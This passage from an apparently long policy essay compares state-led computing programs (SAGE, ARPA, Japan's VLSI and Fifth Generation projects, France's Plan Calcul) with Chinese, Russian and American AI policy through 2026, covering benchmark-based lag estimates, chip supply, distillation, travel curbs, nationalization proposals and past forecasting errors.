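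The Air Force opened the first SAGE center in 1958 and the last of 23 in 1963, at a total cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. Each center had two computers, one on standby, to take in data from more than 100 radars and other sources. The system worked, but by the time it was complete, missiles were a greater threat than bombers. Even so, some centers stayed open into the 1980s.

IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million, according to the National Research Council. The Computer History Museum puts its revenue over the life of the system at more than $1 billion. The technology was probably worth more to IBM than the money. According to History of Computer Communications, a web history, IBM's engineers could not work out how to give their 702 computer enough memory until they learned of Forrester's cores, and in 1954 the company announced two new machines that used them.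 IBM later drew on its SAGE experience for SABRE, an airline reservation system.

SAGE did a similar job to the Soviet M-40, but its technology spread much more freely. MIT licensed core memory to eight computer companies and several memory manufacturers. The System Development Corporation, a nonprofit that wrote the SAGE software, had also trained more than 10,000 employees by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other businesses. As a policy, the corporation did not match rival salary offers, because it saw itself partly as a university for programmers.

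### ARPA's computing office

The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the launch of Sputnik, and ARPA opened a computing office in 1962. The office's first head, J. C. R. Licklider, wanted people to work with computers interactively instead of handing in a job and waiting for the printout. The office had $15 million to spend in 1965, far more than other agencies spent on computing research.

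Licklider and his successors mostly funded teams at a few universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, through multiyear contracts. The program managers were usually researchers who knew the field well and served two-year tours. They did not send proposals to outside reviewers, and to fund a project they needed approval only from the head of the office and the director of ARPA. The office held annual meetings where its teams presented their results and criticized one another's work.

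The manager, the office head and the director form a chain of three approvals, like the hierarchy in Chulkov's model. If each official recognizes half of good untried ideas, the chain passes only 12.5 percent of them. But a researcher whom ARPA turned down could also try the Office of Naval Research or the National Science Foundation. If three such agencies judge independently, a good idea's chance of passing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.125)³, or about 33 percent. Expert managers also help, because a single chain passes 51 percent of good ideas if each of its three officials recognizes 80 percent of them. The real agencies were less independent, since the Office of Naval Research also scouted talent for ARPA.

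The largest early project was Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. It developed time-sharing, in which one computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have the machine to themselves. MIT's computing center and two other organizations had already built such systems, so Project MAC was improving on an existing idea.

When IBM would not modify its machines for the project, MIT hired General Electric. IBM changed its mind after seeing the early results, and by 1967 twenty firms were competing to sell time-shared computing to American businesses. Bell Laboratories, another partner, withdrew in 1969 because a commercial product was still years away, and two of its researchers then wrote Unix, a much simpler operating system. A Soviet institute could hardly have dropped its supplier or left a state project.

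ARPA's method had drawbacks. It concentrated money on a few universities, relied heavily on the judgment of a few managers, and gave a military agency great influence over the direction of computer science. The National Science Foundation partly made up for this by supporting individual researchers at many more universities and putting $66 million into campus computing centers by 1970.

### Japan's VLSI project

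In 1974 Japanese officials and companies learned that IBM was planning a new generation of large computers with much denser memory chips. Kosuke Okuyama, president of the Japanese chip company Floadia, writes that IBM was expected to have chips holding about a million bits by 1980. Japanese firms had just finished developing 4,000-bit chips, and at their usual pace of three years per generation, matching IBM would have taken them until 1988. The very large-scale integration (VLSI) project of 1976 to 1980 was meant to close the gap.

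The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The companies sent researchers to a joint laboratory to work on ways of making finer circuits, limited to topics that the project classed as outside competition between them. They could still compete with the chips they made afterwards. METI, the ministry's successor, reported in 2018 that the project cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. The companies paid the other 60 percent or so, which gave them good reason to want something they could sell.

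Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. METI, which has an interest in crediting its predecessor's work, links the rise to the project, but many other things happened in those thirteen years. Subsidies to the five companies between 1973 and 1984 came to at most 0.3 to 0.5 percent of their sales, too little to pay for such an expansion. If the project mattered a great deal, it was probably because the companies learned from one another.

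The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* calls the project highly successful and says it became a major controversy in trade disputes with the United States.

### The Fifth Generation project

MITI's next famous computing project aimed to develop leading technology rather than catch up. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an overview by Koichi Furukawa, who had worked on the project. Furukawa explains that by 1979 Japanese computers were among the most advanced in the world, and that officials were discussing this change of aim and the risks involved. A committee held more than a hundred meetings before settling on a plan.

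The plan was to build a computer that reasoned from stored knowledge using logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. One rule might be that a parent of your parent is your grandparent. The machine would have about a thousand processors and draw between 100 million and a billion conclusions a second.

The Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to early 1993 at a new institute in Tokyo called ICOT, staffed largely by engineers on loan from companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, and the staff as around 100 young engineers. MITI paid for all of it, so the computer companies had much less at stake than in the VLSI project.

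ICOT built its parallel computers, an operating system for them and a new programming language. But according to the trade publication Tech Monitor, most of the companies built only single prototypes and put none into production. The software needed ICOT's special machines, so when the government offered it free to anyone in 1992, few people could run it. The project then got two more years to move the software to ordinary computers.

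Foreign scientists evaluated the project in June 1992. Rick Stevens wrote in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* that ICOT had shown that logic programming could support a whole computing system, but that its special hardware performed no better than general-purpose hardware. Evan Tick (1992) noted in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that one could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog standard microprocessors, which improved every year. Ehud Shapiro (1992) thought the project had reached its technical goals without proving its approach superior, partly because ICOT had developed the applications in an artificial setting. He wanted the people who needed applications to develop them.

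Most of these evaluators were friends of the project, so their criticisms are stronger evidence than their praise. At the workshop, one logic programming specialist after another urged officials to keep ICOT open, and Shapiro described the event as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI representatives.

Accounts disagree about whether ICOT was too rigid. David Warren argued in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that a fixed length, fixed phases and promised hardware seemed to have prevented changes of direction. The project's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes a more flexible process, in which officials planned and budgeted each stage after seeing the results of the previous one. ICOT did change course on some things. It began with Prolog, an existing logic language, but designed a replacement after finding that Prolog had no good way to express several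 things happening at once. However, it never reconsidered its decision to build special machines for logic programming, even as ordinary computers improved.

In *Report on FGCS Project*, Hervé Gallaire defended ICOT's persistence with one technology. He thought a new research center should work this way, especially when the technology is poorly understood, because its researchers can then study the same problem from several sides. Gallaire acknowledged that he had run a similar European laboratory. His advice makes sense for one laboratory among many, but is riskier for a national program that has no other team working on a different approach.

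Some historians think critics have judged the project by the wrong standard. Garvey argues that it was open, international and aimed at public benefits, and had no plans for commercial products. Hiroyuki Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considers the spread of knowledge the project's most important result, though he doubts that it should be a model for later projects. But even as basic research, the project set out to show how future computers should work, and the industry developed in a different direction.

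### France's Plan Calcul

France adopted the Plan Calcul in 1966, when American firms dominated its computer market. General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, and the American government had blocked the sale of a supercomputer to French nuclear researchers. President de Gaulle's government merged several smaller firms into one favored company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), subsidized it and steered government orders to it. The government also founded a research institute, IRIA.

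CII's first machines relied heavily on an American license. In 1973 it joined Siemens and Philips in a European alliance called Unidata, but in 1975 a new French government abandoned the alliance and arranged CII's merger with Honeywell-Bull, in which an American company had a large stake. The plan had a clear goal, a French alternative to IBM, but it relied on one company and partly protected that company from customer demands. Frey sees the same pattern in French planning generally, and thinks such planning suited predictable progress better than rapid and uncertain change.

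### Comparing the programs

The table includes the Soviet Unified System for comparison.

| Program | Known target | Competing teams | Results reached others | Customers could refuse | Failed line could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Clear task, untried technology | Little; one main design | Yes, through licenses and staff | Not the Air Force's centers, but IBM's commercial buyers could | With difficulty |
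| ARPA computing office | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VLSI project | Yes | Joint research, rival products | Among the five companies | Yes | Fixed term |
| Fifth Generation | No | One approach | Yes | Yes, and they did | Only at the end |
| Plan Calcul | Yes | One favored company | Partly | Private buyers could | Yes, after nine years |
| Unified System | Yes | Few | Within the Soviet bloc | Rarely | No |

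State money worked well when rival teams could use it in different ways, or when companies had to sell the results to customers who could buy elsewhere. The Plan Calcul and the Unified System disappointed even though both had a known target, and the Fifth Generation project found few users even though it published its work and gave away its software.

Japan's Fifth Generation project did not succeed, but the damage was limited because customers could refuse its products. Japanese manufacturers kept making conventional computers, and the country lost about $400 million and some engineers' time. In the Soviet Union, most civilian customers had to use the Unified System for years, so a wrong choice by the state did much more damage than in Japan.

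SAGE worked even though its builders had one main design and had to invent much of the technology, so governments do not always fail when they pick one path at an uncertain frontier. Like the M-40, it had a customer with a precise task and a clear way to tell whether the machine could do it. The Fifth Generation project had no such customer. That may be the more important difference, but two or three cases cannot prove it. SAGE also cost roughly 20 to 30 times as much as the Fifth Generation project, before adjusting for inflation, and few countries could have afforded it.

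### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these programs because they either succeeded spectacularly or disappointed publicly. Sigma, another Japanese government computing project, is less well known, but Gallaire thought it might have made manufacturers reluctant to support ICOT. Similarly, according to *Japanese Research Consortia*, European and North American governments copied Japan's research consortia less because of economic theory than because they had the impression that Japan had used them to great effect.

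Mariko Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why* is less exposed to this problem because it covers many Japanese government-sponsored consortia. It compares the participating companies' patents in the relevant technologies before, during and after each consortium. Consortia did better when members had more to learn from one another, and slightly worse when members competed to sell the same products. They seemed to work best when they concentrated on basic research.

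That last result conflicts with the simple lesson that the VLSI project was the right kind of consortium and the Fifth Generation the wrong kind. The two can be partly reconciled because patents measure inventions, not sales, and a consortium can produce many inventions without giving its members anything customers want to buy.

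## State-led AI programs, 2017 to 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The council wanted to catch up first and lead later, as Japan's trade ministry had. It aimed for Chinese AI to match advanced AI elsewhere by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025, and for the core AI industry to be worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

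The Ministry of Science and Technology named companies to lead in particular fields, and the council did not set up a ministry or a single laboratory to do the work. The first were Baidu in self-driving cars, Alibaba in city management, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, were not among those fields.

Some of the best-known Chinese language models came from outside this group. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, which traded by algorithm. The investor Kai-Fu Lee thinks this background taught the team to get more performance out of its hardware, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉*, 2026). Researchers from Tsinghua, a state university, founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and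 by July investors valued it at about $65 billion.

Lebedev also started his first computer without orders from above, but he had to win over the government, the Academy and the Party to continue, whereas Liang could pay for his own research. A state-led program usually means one whose goals, money or rules come mainly from a government. China's government sets many of the rules and some of the goals, but private investors supply much of the money.

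The Chinese state has since become more involved with these firms. It put 344 billion yuan into the third round of its chip fund in 2024 and created a 60 billion yuan AI fund in 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reports that leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute. Both committees favor a hard line on China, and much of their report argues for new American restrictions.

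In August 2025 the State Council also announced targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Soviet directors met innovation targets with products that were new in name only, and Chinese firms could similarly respond to these targets by installing AI agents that nobody uses.

### Six to nine months behind

The most careful public measurement of China's lag comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics. It gave each AI model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumed that a model's chance of completing a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and chose the values of θ and δ that best fitted all the results.

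DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI, an American agency, estimated that DeepSeek's model lagged American models by about eight months. DeepSeek's own tests suggested about two months, because the company had chosen benchmarks on which its model did well. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on. The agency might have an interest in showing an American lead, but choosing the benchmarks beforehand limits how much that interest could affect the result.

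The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest American ones in a comparison of front-end coding, which produces the part of a program that users see. The headline overstated China's position. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was far behind the most capable American ones at hacking. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models reached step 28.5.

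Chinese models have since improved at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 where the leading closed models stood six to seven months earlier. The House committees argue that the assumption of a six-month lead has failed in cybersecurity, because a Z.ai model matched Mythos Preview only five months after Anthropic had judged it too dangerous for general release. That is only a month short of the assumed lead, however. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the overall American lead was six to nine months.

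CAISI estimates the lag in months, compared with five to ten years for most Soviet computer products in the mid-1980s. Part of the difference is in the technology. A Soviet factory that could copy one American chip still had to learn to make a million of them, but a company that has trained one AI model can duplicate it perfectly at almost no cost. CAISI compares only publicly released models, so its estimate leaves out whatever American firms are holding back.

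### Chips from one supplier

China lags much further in chips and computing capacity. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the country's largest AI sites for the research group Epoch AI. The site is in Inner Mongolia and was built by Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. Outsiders don't know exactly what is in the buildings, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs and estimated the computers' electrical power from how much heat the units could remove. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably installed.

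Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running at the Horinger site. A Huawei 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times the work of an H100. The whole site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that is the world's largest, and even the top of the range would be only about an eighth. The paper projects that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

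The gap between the two countries as a whole is smaller. Wang puts American compute at roughly seven times China's. But Chinese companies get much of their compute from Nvidia chips, which they rent or smuggle, and Huawei alone is a weak replacement. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful.

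American export controls, which succeeded CoCom's, account for much of this. They restrict the machines that make advanced chips and the fast memory that sits beside each processor. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Beijing has responded by pushing its AI companies to buy domestic chips, and Wang says it restricts purchases of Nvidia chips. This is the closest current parallel to the Unified System, in which a government chose one kind of computer for many users. However, Soviet planners chose IBM's architecture to get the software that already ran on it, while Chinese officials are steering firms away from the world standard and the software that Nvidia and its customers have built. Nvidia's programming tools are the main reason developers stay with its chips,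 and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, users' requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Half the users waited 277 milliseconds or less for an answer to begin, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also said each chip earned 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, a report on the Chinese business site 钛媒体.

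These are good speeds, but the company picked the sample, and most of the input was text its system had already processed and stored. The announcement was about running a finished model. Training one is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. In August 2026, it was still disputed whether Chinese firms could train frontier models entirely on domestic chips. That month, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic chips.

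Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, think each company has what the other lacks. Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove that its chips work, and DeepSeek cannot buy enough compute. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's products by 2028 or even 2027. They also call Huawei's software mature, while Epoch AI rated it much lower. Shan and Patel tested the newer Ascend 950, so both judgments may have been right at the time.

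The partnership differs from Soviet practice because DeepSeek published its code under a license that lets anyone use it, including rivals. In the Soviet Union, engineers who needed what Burtsev had learned on the M-40 could not look it up. DeepSeek's code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which gives the company an alternative for as long as it can get them.

*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed foreign sales to serve the home market. Strong demand alone does not distinguish Huawei from a Soviet factory, which could also sell everything it made because goods were scarce. Some of Huawei's demand exists because two governments keep Nvidia's chips from Chinese buyers. But unlike Soviet factories, Huawei has customers that face competition. DeepSeek's users can move to Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai the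 same afternoon, so DeepSeek has a strong reason to complain about a bad chip and help repair it.

### Copying American models

Chinese developers also copy, but they use a new method called distillation, in which engineers put many questions to a strong AI model and train their own model on the answers. According to the House committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a request comes from, to collect answers from American models. American AI companies supplied some of the evidence, and they would benefit from restrictions on Chinese rivals. But Wang, who has written at length about China's engineering strengths, also thinks distillation has helped Chinese engineers stay close to their American rivals.

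Like Soviet copying, distillation can't begin until the original exists. It also transfers only what the original shows to its users. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American companies build their public models to refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a copier few good answers to learn from.

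Copying now takes much less time than it did for Soviet engineers, who needed years to bring a copied chip into production. It also seems to explain less of what Chinese labs have achieved. Kimi K3 could hardly have beaten the American models at front-end coding if Moonshot had only imitated them. Lee says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers about a hardware bottleneck in Nvidia's chips, and that they suggested design changes.

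American companies now use Chinese AI in their products. The House committees questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found the practice already widespread because the models are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. Most are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run the trained model. The committees see this as a trap, like the cheap Huawei telephone equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Even if they are right, Chinese developers have to satisfy foreign customers who can refuse their models, which the designers of the Unified System never had to do.

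### Open models, closed borders

China's State Council has told the industry to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". This policy is nearly the opposite of Soviet secrecy, although the reasons for it are partly political. Publishing a model attracts users abroad and makes it harder for the American government to isolate its developer.

China has tightened travel restrictions on the people who build its AI models. In March 2025 the government reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. By May 2026 people working on strategically important AI projects at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official permission to leave the country, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*, which cites Bloomberg. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs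 from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials had earlier feared that technical information would leak, that Americans would buy valuable know-how, and that executives would be arrested and used as bargaining chips. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) interprets the new rules as a way to protect trade secrets.

Soviet computer designers worked under similar rules. Lebedev's colleagues could read Western books but rarely met their authors, and Chinese researchers can likewise read American papers on the day they appear. The harm would come from lost conversations, including informal ones in which people learn what failed. The harm is probably smaller than in the Soviet case, because many Chinese researchers already work in American laboratories and the two groups know each other. The rules may also discourage students abroad from coming home to jobs they could not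 easily leave.

The two policies could start to conflict. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, Chinese firms would lose some of the foreign customers who now test their work, and smaller Chinese firms might lose access too if the limits were extended to them.

Loyalty matters in Chinese AI mostly because founders fear the state. Wang writes that the leaders of laboratories such as DeepSeek cannot forget Beijing's 2020 campaign against Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. A Soviet official could remove Kitov from his post and end his project, whereas a Chinese official can threaten a founder's company, fortune or freedom to travel. Such threats probably affect which businesses a founder is willing to enter and how readily he buys Huawei's chips when officials ask, though they do not determine which algorithm DeepSeek uses.

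### Frey's warning about centralization

Carl Benedikt Frey expects this kind of pressure to hold China back, because he thinks centralized systems are good at refining known technologies but bad at pioneering new ones. In a 2025 article, he notes that Japanese autoworkers were 17 percent more productive than American ones by 1980, and that about two-thirds of Japanese industrial research went into improving production processes. Japan then stalled when software became the most valuable kind of new product. The United States did better partly because antitrust cases opened markets dominated by IBM and AT&T to new firms.

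He thinks China is now centralizing. Licenses, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable conglomerates, provinces experiment less, and officials chase crude measures such as the number of patents, which produces many worthless patents. He says firms without strong political connections, such as DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative and the least protected. He also criticizes the United States, where noncompete clauses keep engineers from changing employers and a few large companies have been buying stakes in promising AI startups.

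Frey's evidence from AI has not held up well. He wrote that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5 percent on ARC, a test of abstract visual puzzles. A leaner method called program search, in which a computer tries many small programs until one fits the examples, had passed 20 percent. Frey took this as a sign that scaling up a known design was a dead end. But OpenAI's o3 model had scored about 76 percent on the original test in December 2024, nine months before his article appeared. In CAISI's spring 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent of a harder version and DeepSeek V4 solved 46 percent.

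He is partly right. The o3 model improved so much because OpenAI had found a way to train models to work through a problem in steps, so a new idea mattered as well as size. But that idea came from one of the large companies whose dominance worries him, and later leaders in AI have mostly been very large spenders. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan to spend a total of $650 billion, while Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. If frontier experiments cost billions, an economy with thousands of small experimenters may not reach the frontier. It may need several large competitors, which the United States and China both have.

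His prediction about China is hard to test so soon. The lag has stayed near eight months, so China has neither stalled nor caught up. A country that imports American chips and trains its models on the answers of American models would look much the same for a while whether it was going to stall or catch up. DeepSeek's recent history fits his fears, though. The company he praised as an outsider in 2025 now works closely with Huawei, and its staff need permission to travel.

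### When the police are the customer

The best evidence on the other side is *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. The paper studies China's facial recognition companies, which sell software to local police forces. A company that wins a police contract often gets access to surveillance video, which it can use to train its software. Unlike steel, the same data can be used for two products at once, so police video might also improve the software the company sells to shops and banks.

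The economists compared companies that won contracts with one another, because winners may already be better companies than losers. They used the number of surveillance cameras each police agency had to separate contracts that came with a lot of data from those that came with little. They then tracked how much software each company released before and after it won. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than the others.

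State purchases helped in this market but did little for the buyers of Soviet computers, for two reasons. First, many police agencies bought from many competing firms, and no ministry picked a single design. Second, the companies could also sell improved products to private customers, so they had a reason to use what they had learned. A Soviet factory that solved a problem for the air-defense forces usually could not sell the solution to a chemical plant.

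The finding also suggests that political control does not always slow technology. In related work with Andrew Kao, the same economists found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after protests. The wish to control people therefore created demand for the software, which improved as a result. In the Soviet Union, political control did the most harm when officials used it to judge ideas and designers, as with Kitov's network. Facial recognition gave the authorities the control they wanted, but a technology that let people organize or publish freely would probably fare worse.

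The result may not carry over to language models. Developers train these models mostly on internet text, and the Chinese police have no special supply of it. Their customers are mainly businesses and the public. The study also measures how much software firms produced, which does not show whether any of it extended the frontier. Frey and the three economists could therefore both be right if state contracts help many competing firms improve a known kind of product, while concentrated control makes the next kind harder to find.

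### Russia

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019, two years after telling schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Sberbank, the country's largest bank and majority state-owned, became the main force behind the program. Sberbank and the internet company Yandex build the leading Russian models.

Russia's program has neither the broad competition nor the private capital of China's. Sanctions since 2022 have cut off legal purchases of advanced chips, and many specialists have left the country. Yandex began training one of its main 2025 models from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had published. Soviet engineers took years to reproduce System/360 from manuals and smuggled machines, whereas Yandex could download its starting point for free. But this approach leaves Russian developers dependent on what a foreign company decides to publish. Kiselev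 blames insecure property and concentrated power for Russia's position. Sanctions and emigration are a simpler explanation for the last few years, though a very small group of people made the decision that led to both.

### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, whose urgency he misleadingly compared with that of the Manhattan Project. The order tells the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories into one platform, on which researchers can train specialized AI models and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. It gives the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. The mission's subjects include nuclear fusion, new materials and biotechnology.

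The government is still not in charge of frontier AI. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, so it buys or borrows models from competing companies. If one model performs poorly, the department's scientists can use another. These scientists are also demanding users who know what they want to calculate, as Kisunko did when he ordered a computer for missile defense.

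Getting the data will be harder. Glushkov's network failed largely because ministries did not want to share figures with each other. The Department of Energy has a large advantage over Glushkov because it has authority over its own laboratories, but much of the country's scientific data belongs to other agencies. The president's science adviser is supposed to coordinate them but, like the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology, can ask other agencies to cooperate but does not run them. An executive order also cannot create new funding, which has to come from Congress.

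The department has said it wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Research productivity has no agreed measure, so officials will be able to announce success under almost any outcome. The individual problems on the list are easier to judge, as was the M-40's task of destroying a warhead.

### Should the public own AI companies?

In 2026 American politicians began debating policies much closer to Soviet ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the largest AI companies. Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about buying shares or sharing profits. Adam Thierer describes the proposal and the talks in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets.

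Thierer opposes all such plans. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns a company outright, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes, but thinks both have the same result. Once the government is an owner, he argues, officials have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and politics replaces the competition that would have shown which ideas were good. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

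The journalist Spencer Ackerman would go much further than Sanders. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) argues that the government should seize the AI companies without paying their owners, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Ackerman believes that a handful of untrustworthy men control a weapon of mass destruction and that the public should take it from them. So many readers mistook his proposal for a bailout that he reprinted the column in his newsletter with an explanatory note. One reader had pointed out that France paid enormous sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s.

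Soviet history supports part of Thierer's case. The state owned everything, and its planners eventually chose one design for most users, a choice that was hard to reverse. But he is too quick to infer that a government that owns shares will choose the technology. A government that held half of each company's shares, collected dividends and never voted would have no say over research. Most of the damage in Soviet computing came from the lack of alternatives, so the main questions about any plan are how many independent teams would remain and whether their customers could leave.

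Even a passive stake could weaken competition a little. If one AI company takes $1 billion of profit from another, a shareholder who owns half of only the winner gains $500 million, but one who owns half of both breaks even. A government that owned half of both would have no financial reason to want them to compete, and if it took an active role, it might tell them to stop. Ackerman's plan would put all the companies under a single owner, although customers could still switch to Chinese open-weight models unless the government banned them.

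Evidence that nationalization slows technical progress would probably not trouble Ackerman. He is worried about who holds the power, and someone who thinks AI might kill large numbers of people could see slower progress as a benefit. Soviet political control is more relevant to his concern. The Soviet state used its ownership of laboratories to decide who could work, travel and publish. A government that had seized the AI companies could pressure researchers in the same way, and it would also control the systems they built.

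## Forecasting state technology programs, 1957 to 2026

How closely a government should direct AI depends partly on what it expects rival governments to achieve. People have forecast the results of other countries' state programs since the early Cold War, and several of the most influential forecasts were badly wrong.

### Soviet missiles and national income

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In November a committee advising President Eisenhower warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, or even by 1959 with a crash effort. Khrushchev encouraged these fears by saying his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

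Satellite photographs ended the alarm over Soviet missiles in September 1961, when American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND, later put the number at four, all at one site, at a time when the United States had about forty. The analysts had worked out what Soviet factories could build and assumed that Soviet leaders would order it. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets could have built many more missiles in those years but had decided not to.

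American secrecy made the mistake harder to correct because the estimates rested on classified studies that few outsiders could challenge. People at RAND believed they were trying to prevent a surprise nuclear attack, and Ellsberg and a colleague did not join its generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. The public learned of the lower count only in October 1961, from a Defense Department official's speech.

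Economists overestimated future Soviet growth. In the 1961 edition of his widely used textbook, Paul Samuelson wrote that Soviet national income might overtake American income as early as 1984, and more probably by 1997. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same dates if the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one in 1961 and the American economy grew by 3 percent a year. The two economies would be equal in 1985 with Soviet growth of 6 percent, or in 1997 with growth of 5 percent. If Soviet growth slowed to 3 percent, the Soviet economy would never catch up.

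Soviet growth slowed, and the 1980 edition of Samuelson's *Economics* moved its forecast dates for the Soviet economy to overtake the American one to 2002 and 2012. Secrecy and unreliable statistics made the Soviet economy hard to measure, but the larger error was to assume that a country catching up would keep growing as fast after the easy gains ran out.

### Cybernetics, Japan and DeepSeek

The CIA was alarmed by Soviet cybernetics in the early 1960s because it mistook scientists' enthusiasm for government policy, not because facts were hidden. Japan's Fifth Generation project was open from the start, and its published goals caused alarm abroad. In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan was challenging the American lead in computing. DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, began its Strategic Computing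 Initiative the same year, partly in response to Japan's project, which proved premature. John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas (2020) write in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that the DARPA program spent about $100 million a year until 1993 in pursuit of what people would now call AGI, and that DARPA misjudged how ready the field was.

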